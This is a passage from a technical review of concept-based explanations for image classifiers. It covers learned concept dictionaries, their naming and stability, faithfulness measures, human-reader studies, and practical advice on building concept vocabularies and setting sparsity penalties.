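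The two counts can differ greatly because positive and negative contributions may cancel. Suppose one concept contributes 9 to a class score, twenty others contribute 0.5 each and eighteen contribute −0.5 each. The score is 10, so the first concept alone reaches 90 per cent of it. But the absolute contributions add up to 28, and it takes 37 concepts to cover 95 per cent of that.

### Naming brings back the word list

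The word list determines the names of the autoencoder's units but has no effect on the autoencoder itself. Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the units got these more specific names. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known bridge of each type. Two units named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a longer list, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a shorter one.

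These changes are less disruptive than the ones in SpLiCE, because a new word can rename a unit but can't make another unit inactive, as "lemon" did to "fruit". The classifier's predictions and weights also stay the same. However, a unit always gets the nearest word in the vocabulary, even if no word fits. In a survey, 22 people found the images that most strongly activated a unit less consistent when the unit's decoder vector was further from its name.

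Rao and colleagues also compared the units with human labels, using the 102 scene attributes in SUN as the word list. The average Jaccard index was 18.3 per cent. Scoring images directly with CLIP's text vectors gave 22.0 per cent, so learning the directions didn't improve agreement with the human labels here.

An editing experiment gives better evidence that some names are right. The training images showed land birds on land and water birds on water. Rao and colleagues kept five concepts per class, which for land birds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". Deleting the concepts that don't name birds from both classes raised accuracy on test images with mixed backgrounds from 82.8 to 89.4 per cent. Deleting the bird concepts instead lowered it to 60.8 per cent. The names were informative enough to distinguish bird concepts from background concepts, although "clic" means nothing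 to a reader.

### Names that also determine the scores

Discover-then-Name needs CLIP, because matching a unit directly to a word requires a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The Mechanistic CBM of De Santis and colleagues works with any image network. It trains an ℓ1 autoencoder on the network's activations, removes units that are almost never active, and shows GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate each remaining unit and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a name that fits the first group, and the method then merges units with nearly identical names.

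De Santis and colleagues regard each name as a hypothesis about what the unit detects, so they train a new concept layer instead of using the unit's activations as concept scores. This layer learns from GPT-4.1's labels for up to about 1,000 images per concept, and a sparse linear layer then predicts the class. A different name would change the labels and therefore the concept detector, so naming has more influence here than in Discover-then-Name.

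These are the accuracies in per cent at an NCC of 5. The skin lesion dataset has seven diagnoses.

| Model | 200 bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1 | 64.6 | not run |
| Label-Free CBM | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |
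| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 46.7 |

The comparison with Discover-then-Name reflects differences in the underlying networks as well as in the concepts. The other models use networks already trained to classify the same dataset, while Discover-then-Name uses CLIP's general embeddings. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, a network already trained on the same bird dataset also made random concepts appear to work well.

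De Santis and colleagues tested VLG-CBM by replacing its bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and having its object detector label the training images as usual. The model came close to the original network's accuracy while using only one or two concepts per decision. The detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of the species assigned that phrase, so a positive label almost identifies the species. VLG-CBM's high accuracy with few concepts, which seemed to show that leakage was under control, is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are meaningful. De Santis and colleagues then modified VLG-CBM to search every image for every concept, which made it less accurate with both real and random words.

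The Mechanistic CBM was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5. At an NCC of 10 or more, the two were about equally accurate, so accuracy at those levels is weak evidence of the names' quality.

The labels are another weak point. The concept layer's average AUC on the bird images was 0.90, but this measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which also supplied the test labels. When De Santis and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 against human bird attributes, its labels matched 69.5 per cent of the time with 25 images per request and 74.0 per cent with one. On a simple random sample of images, always answering "absent" would probably score higher. The human labels are also noisy, which limits what the comparison can show.

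In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) learn concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation and add a gate that selects them separately for each image. The gate subtracts a learned offset from each concept's score and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet, an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts stayed active per image, and accuracy was 79.0 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network. On bird images, the gate left 81 of 200 concepts active.

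A person has to name each concept by looking at the images that activate it, and Schrodi and colleagues did this only for the first ten ImageNet classes. The concepts for one picture of an electric ray included "blue dotted ray skin", "dotted ray skin", "blue/green dots" and one labelled with a question mark. The first three look like one idea split into several units.

### Different seeds, different concepts

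SpLiCE's fit is a convex problem, so repeating it with the same word list and λ gives the same explanation. Training an autoencoder is not a convex problem, and runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues pair each concept vector in one dictionary with a vector in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, and they call that average the stability. In the lemon example, the two dictionaries with a merged unit have a stability of 0.85.

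For Top-K autoencoders on DINOv2, a large vision model, stability was only about 0.5 across four runs that differed only in their random seed. Changing 5 or 10 per cent of the training data had a similar effect. In one example, the closest match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" concept scored 0.58. Fel and colleagues interpret 0.5 as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being new. The average alone can't establish that, because it would also be 0.5 if every concept had changed moderately.

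Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of actual activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. In the lemon example, this would exclude the mixed vector (1, −0.2), because averaging activations from the three kinds of image cannot produce a vector in that direction. It would still allow both merged dictionaries. Fel and colleagues report that the method is about as stable as classical dictionary learning, and that a relaxed version, which allows small departures from the averages, rebuilds activations as well as standard autoencoders do. The relaxed version also did consistently well on tests of whether the dictionaries recover known class directions and separate artificial mixtures of images.

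More detailed evidence comes from language models and may not carry over to vision. Paulo and Belrose count a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same unit in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 32,000 units shared 42 per cent of them. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 units shared 30 per cent. The similarities in Pythia formed a cluster of close matches and a cluster of poor ones, as Fel and colleagues assumed for vision. With nine runs, about 35 per cent of the units in a typical Pythia dictionary appeared in no other run.

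Larger dictionaries and more active units reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than Top-K ones at similar sparsity. The lemon example may explain why, since only the ℓ1 penalty differed between the clean and mixed pairs of vectors. Some units that appeared in only one run had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses concepts that another would find.

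In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that stable units carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable unit had little effect. Unstable units mostly responded to rare surface forms in text, which have no obvious counterpart in photographs. Groups of these units covered the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, but each run divided a subspace into units differently. If vision models behave the same way, comparing groups of related units would give steadier results than comparing single units, as adding the weights of synonyms does for a fixed word list.

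### Whether learned concepts account for the output

A stable dictionary may still fail to explain the model's decisions. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this by predicting each class score directly from the explanation:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik p_k

Here p_k is the score of concept k and α_ik is its stated importance for class i. They apply this to the final layer, where the actual class scores are also weighted sums, so a perfect explanation of this form exists. One of their two error measures is half the total absolute difference between the predicted and actual class probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

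To compare their error measure with earlier ones, Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation and replaced its importances with random numbers. Their error rose from 0 to 0.86. An earlier measure still gave a perfect score, because it rebuilds the embedding from the concepts and feeds it to the original final layer without using the importances. De Santis and colleagues ran a similar reconstruction check on their autoencoders and recovered more than 96 per cent of the original accuracy. This shows that the units preserve the information, but not that a short list of them explains a decision.

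Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, using five concepts per output. On a dataset of 101 object classes, the autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195, and the next best method had 0.384. Two methods based on non-negative matrix factorisation had errors of 0.628 and 0.878. One of those two picked the same top class as the model for 98.9 per cent of images, so a method can usually match the model's top class and still have large errors in its probabilities.

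A method that represents each concept by several directions had a smaller error than the autoencoder when predicting attributes of celebrity portraits. On the object dataset, the autoencoder's errors fell at first and then fluctuated as the number of concepts increased. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That is a strict judgment of an error of 0.195, since any five-concept explanation has to leave something out, but an error of that size still puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The measure also ignores concept names, so an explanation could have zero error even if it labeled a bridge "prague".

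### The choices that remain

Learning the vocabulary removes a common error, where a concept is missing only because nobody thought to list it. A concept can still be missing if the training images rarely show it or the dictionary is too small to include it. Rao and colleagues found no detailed bird parts among the concepts learned from CC3M, which they attribute to the dataset's size and nature.

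The analyst also has to make several decisions that a supplied word list doesn't require:

| | Discover-then-Name | Mechanistic CBM | Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images used to learn concepts | CC3M | the task's training images | the task's training images |
| Size of the dictionary | 8,192 units (ResNet-50) | 512 to 8,192 units, of which 73 to 2,648 concepts remain | 200 to 3,000 concepts |
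| How the analyst chose the settings | zero-shot accuracy on rebuilt ImageNet embeddings | reconstruction, sparsity, accuracy and manual inspection | balance of accuracy and sparsity |
| Source of names | nearest of 20,000 words | GPT-4.1 | a person |

Rao and colleagues tried five penalties and three dictionary sizes, and selected the weakest penalty and the largest dictionary, so a wider search might have produced a different vocabulary. They chose these settings using ImageNet accuracy, so the concepts were not entirely independent of the tasks. De Santis and colleagues found no setting that worked for all their datasets. Their λ varied by a factor of four, and they kept dictionaries small partly because labeling each concept with GPT-4.1 cost about 14 cents.

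The published margins of error don't measure how much the explanations would change with a newly learned dictionary. De Santis and colleagues averaged three runs of the Mechanistic CBM and report a variation of about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but all three runs used the same annotations. Schrodi and colleagues also kept one set of concepts for all their runs.

With a learned vocabulary, the analyst therefore mostly chooses the training images, dictionary size, sparsity setting and naming method instead of the concepts themselves, and the random seed also affects the result. These choices are harder for a reader to check. A reader can notice that "bed" is missing from a word list, but can't tell from a finished dictionary that a different λ would have split "bed" from "pillow".

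## Studies with human readers

Researchers can use human labels to determine whether the concepts in an explanation are present in a picture, but they need experiments with people to find out how many concepts a reader can check and whether reading them helps anyone predict a model's output or catch its mistakes. Three of these experiments are directly relevant to vocabulary and sparsity, though two of them mainly measured what readers liked or trusted.

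### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes a scene classifier had predicted.

Three groups used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, which the researchers produced by varying the ℓ1 penalty. These participants ticked every listed concept they could see in the photograph, and the interface added up the weights to score each class. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class and no concepts.

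| What participants saw | Participants | Present concepts recognised (%) | Model's prediction identified (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | 25 | none to recognise | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Random guessing would identify 25 per cent of the predictions. For the concept groups, the predicted class is the one that scores highest based on the participant's ticks, whatever class the participant then chose. The software handled the weights, so the task tested whether people could recognise the concepts more than whether they understood the explanation.

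The results had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. These probably describe differences between participants, in which case the gap between 64.8 and 60.0 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points and is no evidence that concepts work better than examples. The 15-point fall in recognition from 8 concepts to 32 is more convincing, with a standard error of about 7 points. The smaller fall from 16 to 32 could easily be chance.

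Long lists may tire people, but they also contain different concepts from short ones. One 32-concept screen included "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", while a practice example with a shorter list included "wall", "sky" and "floor". Weakening the penalty added concepts that are harder to spot, so the experiment changed the difficulty of the concepts along with their number. Comparing how well people recognise the same eight concepts in a short list and a long one would separate the effect of list length from that of concept difficulty.

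Recognising a smaller share of the concepts didn't make the predictions noticeably worse. A longer explanation probably spreads the score over more concepts, so each mistake matters less.

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concept labels, picked the same class as the model. A participant who labelled every concept correctly would therefore have identified every prediction. This isolates the effect of human error but leaves out photographs for which the explanation and the model pick different classes.

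### The limit of 32

In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with up to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A chart showed them how often each kind agreed with the model, and the longer ones agreed more often. The most popular limit was 16, chosen by 33 per cent, followed by 8 (28 per cent) and 32 (21 per cent). Only 6 per cent chose 64, which leaves about 12 per cent for 4.

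Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on participants' preferences, since nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts and performance did not change abruptly at 32. About 73 per cent of participants preferred 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a lower limit. Those preferences also depend on how much each extra concept increased agreement in the chart used in the study. The researchers expect that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations.

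Bhalla and colleagues justify making SpLiCE's explanations sparse by citing the limit and linguistic studies in which people describe an object with up to 20 properties. However, the limit comes from class-level lists, which include concepts absent from the photograph. Twenty active concepts per image may well be easier to check than twenty per class, but this study didn't test that.

### Preferences between SpLiCE and other methods

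In their user study, Bhalla and colleagues picked twenty random ImageNet photographs and showed people the six most important concepts from each of two methods. One method was SpLiCE, and the other was either the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues or IP-OMP, which rebuilds CLIP embeddings from concepts chosen for a specific task and allows negative weights. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the image, its relevance to the model's prediction, and how informative it was.

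SpLiCE did significantly better than both competing methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant difference on relevance to the prediction, the question closest to whether the concepts explain the decision. They also don't give the number of participants in the text, so the strength of the result is hard to judge.

The methods used different vocabularies and also chose and weighted concepts differently, so the readers' ratings can't isolate the effect of vocabulary. SpLiCE may also have benefited from class names in its vocabulary, since "clock" will look highly relevant to a photograph of a digital clock. Every explanation had six concepts, so the ratings can't show which sparsity level is best.

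The model had classified all twenty photographs correctly. When a prediction is correct, a good description of the picture is nearly the same as a good explanation of the prediction, but the two differ when the model is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a lemon for a tennis ball, a faithful explanation might include "tennis" or "felt", neither of which is in the picture. Readers rating relevance to the image would score that explanation lower than one with "citrus" and "yellow", which hides the mistake. The study therefore doesn't test whether SpLiCE helps people notice or understand errors.

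### Trust in the Clarity study

Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people through Prolific, another site for paid studies, and showed each person 30 bird images with up to 70 of the model's active concepts per image. A number beside each concept gave its contribution to the classification, with supporting concepts in green and opposing ones in red. Participants judged from the concepts alone whether the classification was correct, on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("almost sure it's RIGHT"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

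| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 | 0.0001 |
| Concept precision | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 | 0.24 |

The study collected 1,500 ratings, but each correlation is based on the average trust in each of a handful of models. The study used 100 photographs and 800 image-explanation pairs, which implies eight models, and the p-values are consistent with that number. With eight data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between sparsity and trust runs from about −0.13 to 0.92, so sparsity could be strongly related to trust or unrelated to it. The interval for precision runs from 0.70 to 0.99. The study therefore can't show that Clarity, which combines sparsity, precision and accuracy, correlates with trust more strongly than precision alone.

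The eight models also fall into two groups. The predictor-based models averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while the CLIP-based models averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust, even if it can't rank the models within either group.

Panousis and Marcos also fitted a regression that predicts trust from Clarity and sparsity together, and sparsity had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence that the length of an explanation doesn't matter to readers, because Clarity already includes sparsity and the regression has only eight data points. Still, the results fit the idea that people care more about whether the listed concepts are right than about how many there are. The results can't show whether the choice of concept vocabulary matters, because all the models used the same 312 bird attributes.

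Participants tended to give lower ratings to models that were right more often, although the trend wasn't significant. The question they were answering had a correct answer, so if the explanations had helped them, they should have rated the more accurate models higher. Panousis and Marcos argue that people can't judge correctness when the concepts are misleading. Readers may also have believed any model that named visible features, whether or not it got the species right. Comparing the ratings for correct and incorrect classifications by the same model would help to settle this, and the data should already exist.

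### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

A reader can usually check an explanation only against the picture, not against the model. A program that ignored the classifier and printed the attributes a human annotator had marked for each photograph would have perfect concept precision. People would probably find its lists relevant and trust them, but the lists would contain no information about how the classifier works.

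An accurate explanation can also lower readers' trust in a model. In the example from Debole and colleagues, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to classify a face. An explanation that lists "necktie" correctly describes what the model used, even though there is no necktie in the picture. Low trust in the model is appropriate here, but it would count against the explanation in a study that used trust to measure quality.

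Explanations may also raise trust regardless of their content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence and didn't evaluate what each one said. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studied decisions made with AI advice and found that trust correlated positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78 across tasks) and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). More trust helps when the advice is good and hurts when it is bad, so an average trust score can't show whether people are better off.

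### Whether readers catch the model's mistakes

A better experiment records what people decide when the model is right and when it is wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) did this with 705 participants across two studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They limited each bottleneck model to six concepts, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. Each participant classified ten items, two of which the model got wrong. One group had no help, one saw the model's label, one saw the label and the concepts, and one could also change the concepts and see the label update.

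In the first study, participants sorted emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". Accuracy was 76 per cent without help, 81 per cent with only the model's label and 83 per cent in both concept groups. The three groups with help did not differ significantly overall. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. The figures imply that both groups were right about 87 per cent of the time on the other emails, so the concepts helped people reject bad advice without making them reject much good advice. The evidence is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.047 and each person saw only two emails that the model got wrong.

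The second study used photographs of two sparrow species and more visible concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts improve decisions only when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively interact with the model. The condition that concepts be easy to identify comes closest to a finding about vocabulary, but the studies don't isolate its effect because the emails were also a more familiar task than the birds.

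*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), reported less encouraging results. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten skin images with help from a 22-concept bottleneck model, and 104 lay participants played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The skin model was wrong on three of the ten images, so a participant who always agreed with it would have been only 70 per cent accurate.

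Only seven of the twelve experts changed a concept, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option. Furby and colleagues report that these interventions often increased trust, which was sometimes misplaced. All the experts saw concepts and could change them, so only the blackjack study includes a comparison with a model that gave no explanations.

Neither team tested whether changing the number of concepts or replacing the word list affects how well people catch the model's mistakes. Such a study would need many participants because each person sees only a few of those mistakes.

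Some researchers replace the human reader with a language model to make such tests cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) does this for simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. The language model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the other model, and then examples with that model's predictions. Finally, it predicts the other model's outputs for new inputs, and its score is the share it gets right.

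*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A capable model might recognise a bedroom in the input and correctly predict that the classifier did too. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped unless it is compared with the score from a run without the explanation.

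## How to build a vocabulary, set the penalty and check the result

An analyst has to decide the purpose of an explanation first, then the vocabulary, then the penalty. The vocabulary comes before the penalty because the same λ gives different numbers of active concepts with different vocabularies. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, and the others follow from theory or from results on related problems. No published study seems to have tested the whole sequence.

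### The purpose decides which words belong on the list

To check whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on things it should ignore, an analyst needs a vocabulary that includes artefacts and surroundings, such as "ruler", "ink mark" and "hair", because the explanation can only contain concepts on the list. Someone explaining a single diagnosis to a dermatologist needs clinical terms instead, such as "irregular border".

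A concept list made for one purpose can be unsuitable for the other. Oikarinen and colleagues usually asked GPT-3 for a class's surroundings as well as its features, but for the 200 bird species they asked only for features. The resulting 211 concepts work well for comparing plumage, but would be a poor choice for testing whether a model recognises gulls by the sea behind them.

Theoretical work also supports using different concepts to build a model than to audit one. In *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar consider a confounder, such as training photographs in which the dogs are outdoors and the cats indoors. They show that a linear model fitted to one concept's scores avoids the resulting bias only if the concept's vector is at right angles to the confounder's. Anyone building a new model should therefore leave out "grass" and "sofa", while anyone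 auditing an existing model should include them.

The vocabulary's level of detail also matters. "Beak" separates birds from mammals but doesn't help distinguish two sparrow species. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories and write separate concept lists for the categories and the classes. Separate lists should also stop a specific word from displacing a general one, as "lemon" displaced "fruit", but this benefit is inferred from the selection rule and has not been tested.

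### Collect candidates, then filter them

Candidate concepts usually come from a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. They also tried ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, which worked nearly as well on four datasets. On the bird dataset, however, accuracy fell from 74 to 2 per cent because ConceptNet contains nothing about names such as "Groove billed Ani". They warn that an automatically generated list can miss important concepts, and suggest working with a human expert.

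Their five filters have become a common starting point. These are the rules, with the number of concepts that each one removed from an initial 177 for CIFAR-10:

| Filter | Removes a concept if | Removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Similarity to a class name | its text similarity to the name exceeds 0.85 | 10 | "a car", "animal" |
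| Similarity to another concept | its text similarity to a concept already listed exceeds 0.9 | 10 | "the ocean" (duplicates "the sea") |
| Presence in the data | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below 0.25 | 7 | "passengers", "long legs" |
| Learnability | the unit trained to detect it matches CLIP's scores with a similarity below 0.45 | 5 | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

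Oikarinen and colleagues compute the two text similarities by combining CLIP's text encoder with a second model trained on sentences. Once the concept layer has been trained, the learnability filter compares each unit's scores on validation images with CLIP's. It first cubes both sets of scores so that the highest-scoring images count most.

The filters hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model was 86.3 per cent accurate with all of them and 86.6 per cent with none. On ImageNet, switching off any one filter left accuracy at 71.9 per cent, except for the one that removes similar concepts. Without it, the list grew to 6,515 concepts, training could not make the final layer sparse enough, and accuracy was 70.9 per cent.

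Oikarinen and colleagues expected this, since they designed the filters to improve explanations, but their evidence for the improvement comes from a single class, "automobile". Without filters, the three largest weights for that class went to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. With filters, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" had the largest weights. The example makes a convincing case for filtering out class names and duplicates, but the cutoffs came from trial and error and are best treated as defaults.

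An analyst should read the words the filters deleted before accepting the result. The CIFAR-10 filters deleted "legs" and "long legs" as absent from the dataset, even though it contains many horses and deer. This probably happened because CLIP gives low scores to such small images. The filters also deleted "large, bulging eyes" as a duplicate of "large eyes", although bulging eyes are a good way to recognise a frog.

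The cutoffs don't carry over to other scoring models or datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the presence cutoff from 0.25 to 0.26 for birds and 0.28 for ImageNet. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the filters to chest x-rays, using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It allows concepts of up to 50 characters, removes any whose similarity to a class label or another concept is above 0.9, and keeps only those whose highest score on the training images is at least 0.2. Comparing every pair is too slow for very large lists, so *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares each concept only with its 64 nearest neighbours.

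Whether to filter out concepts that resemble class names also depends on the purpose. *CEIR* (2023) keeps them and tags them with the class, because it aims to represent images rather than explain a classification.

### Check that the scores follow the concept

The presence filter relies on CLIP's scores, which can be high for a concept that isn't in the image. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how well the scores separate images that contain a concept from images that don't. They compared the average score of a concept that belongs to one class, such as a part of an animal, across images of that class where the concept is visible, images of that class where it isn't, and images of another class.

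| Dataset | Same class, concept present | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept had the higher average, so 0.5 is chance level. The scores mostly reflect the class. A score for "tail" indicates that the picture shows an animal that normally has a tail, but gives very little information about whether the tail is visible.

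The analyst can use the same comparison to check any vocabulary. For each concept that matters to the conclusion, the analyst collects images of one class, some with the concept and some without it, and sees whether the concept's scores differ. Comparing across classes would be misleading, since a score that reflects only the class would pass. If the scores don't differ within the class, a detector trained on labelled images is the better option, as the Clarity results on precision also suggest.

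Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that noise in one concept's scores also distorts the weights of the others. Including a word that CLIP can't detect can therefore distort the rest of the explanation. The analyst can remove the word or, as U-ACE does, penalise it more heavily.

### Choose a varied set that leaves little out

Filtering often leaves too many candidates. LaBo, the bottleneck model behind several of the earlier comparisons, has a more systematic way to choose among them. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, split them into short phrases and removed the class names. For each class y, they then looked for the subset C_y of the candidates S_y that maximises

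α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂).

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts. D(c) measures discriminability, which is high when a concept's average CLIP score is concentrated on a few classes rather than spread evenly. The second sum measures coverage. For every candidate c₁, it takes the cosine similarity φ to the most similar chosen concept c₂, so it is high when every candidate is similar to at least one chosen concept.

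Suppose the candidates for "lemon" are "yellow skin", "bright yellow peel" and "oval shape". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the third. Choosing "yellow skin" gives a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. Adding "bright yellow peel" raises this by only 0.1, while adding "oval shape" raises it by 0.5. Because each concept adds less coverage as the subset grows, a greedy search that always adds the concept that raises coverage most is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best possible coverage.

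D is the negative entropy of a concept's scores after rescaling them to add up to 1 over the classes. It varies little when the scores come from CLIP. For example, a concept that scores 0.25 for one class and 0.20 for nine others has a D of −2.300, and one that scores the same for all ten has a D of −2.303. The balance between α and β therefore has to be tuned to the data, which Yang and colleagues did on a development set.

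Selection helped most when training images were scarce. With one image per class, average accuracy over eleven datasets was 63.0 per cent with phrases selected using both terms, 59.2 per cent with candidates chosen at random and 54.6 per cent with the phrases most similar to the class. The most similar phrases presumably did worse than random ones because they repeat each other. With all the training images, the three methods were within one percentage point of one another.

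Human judgements were less favourable to LaBo's selection of concepts. Annotators looked at the ten images that CLIP scored highest for each concept and picked the ones the concept described. On average over the datasets, they picked 14.1 per cent of the images for concepts selected by LaBo and 22.5 per cent for concepts selected at random, although LaBo's selection did better on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues suggest that discriminative concepts are more specific and so harder for CLIP to recognise. An analyst who selects concepts this way should therefore check CLIP's scores again afterwards.

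Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theory explains what a good set has to achieve. They compare a model limited to the concepts with one that uses the whole embedding. The embedding has d entries, there are n training images, and the right output is a noiseless linear function of the embedding. If R_b is the expected squared error of the unrestricted model, the concept model's error is

(1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) R_b + n(1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))) ε,

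where |C| is the number of concepts. The term ε is the squared length of the part of the true weight vector that no combination of the concept vectors can reproduce. With 512 entries, 100 images and ε = 0, the error is 82 per cent of R_b for 50 concepts and 88 per cent for 200. A short list is therefore better, provided it leaves nothing out. If it does leave something out, ε enters with a factor of 0.35 here, and the factor grows with the number of images.

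The formula is exact for a procedure that fits weights to the whole embedding and then discards the part outside the concepts' span. A bottleneck model normally fits its weights to the concept scores directly. In this noiseless setting, with ε at zero and 50 independent concepts, it would need only 50 images to have no error. The numbers therefore understate the benefit of a good short list, but the advice stays the same.

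The advice applies only to prediction. ε depends on what the concept vectors span, so replacing 50 sensible words with 50 meaningless mixtures of their vectors would not change the formula's result. Complete lists can also be hard to keep short. With one training image per class, LaBo's accuracy rose from 41.9 per cent with one concept per class to 63.0 per cent with 50, which suggests that its shorter lists left out too much. With all the training images, accuracy with ten concepts per class was within about a percentage point of accuracy with 50.

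### Test whether the vocabulary is large enough

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether a vocabulary is large enough. The test erases every concept in the vocabulary from each image's embedding and measures the share of images whose prediction changes. If few predictions change, the model must be using something that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

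The answer depends on how the concepts are erased. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods:

- Ortho makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and preserves the others.
- SpLiCE erasure sets the concepts' weights to zero and rebuilds the embedding from what remains.
- LEACE uses labelled images to find the smallest linear edit after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

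Canizales and colleagues tested different vocabulary sizes on CLIP, used as a zero-shot classifier of ten kinds of animal and object. With 50 concepts, LEACE changed 87.5 per cent of predictions, but the other two methods each changed fewer than half. With 150 concepts, all three methods changed at least 75 per cent, and the researchers chose that size. They had ranked the concepts by average absolute score on the images. When they ranked them by frequency in captions instead, they needed 650 concepts to reach the same level.

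This test sets a useful minimum, but meaningless vectors can pass it too. Erasing 150 random directions with Ortho removes about 29 per cent of the squared length of a 512-entry embedding on average. Erasing 512 independent directions removes everything, so any vocabulary of 512 independent vectors would pass. The analyst should also run the test with an equal number of random vectors and compare the results. This recommendation is an inference from the geometry, since Canizales and colleagues compared only different orderings of real words.

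### Set the penalty by the number of concepts

With the vocabulary fixed, the analyst chooses how many concepts an explanation should have and adjusts λ until the fit produces that number. λ has to be tuned again for each new vocabulary. Oikarinen and colleagues set their penalty this way. Without the penalty, ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.0 to 74.1 per cent, but the ten largest contributions in their example accounted for almost none of the decision.

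The share of concepts left active is a poor target for setting the penalty, because a small share of a large vocabulary can still be too many concepts for a reader. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* tried seven penalties to find one that kept more than 10 per cent of the concepts active. With 2,048 candidates, that is over 200 active concepts, far above the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for readers.

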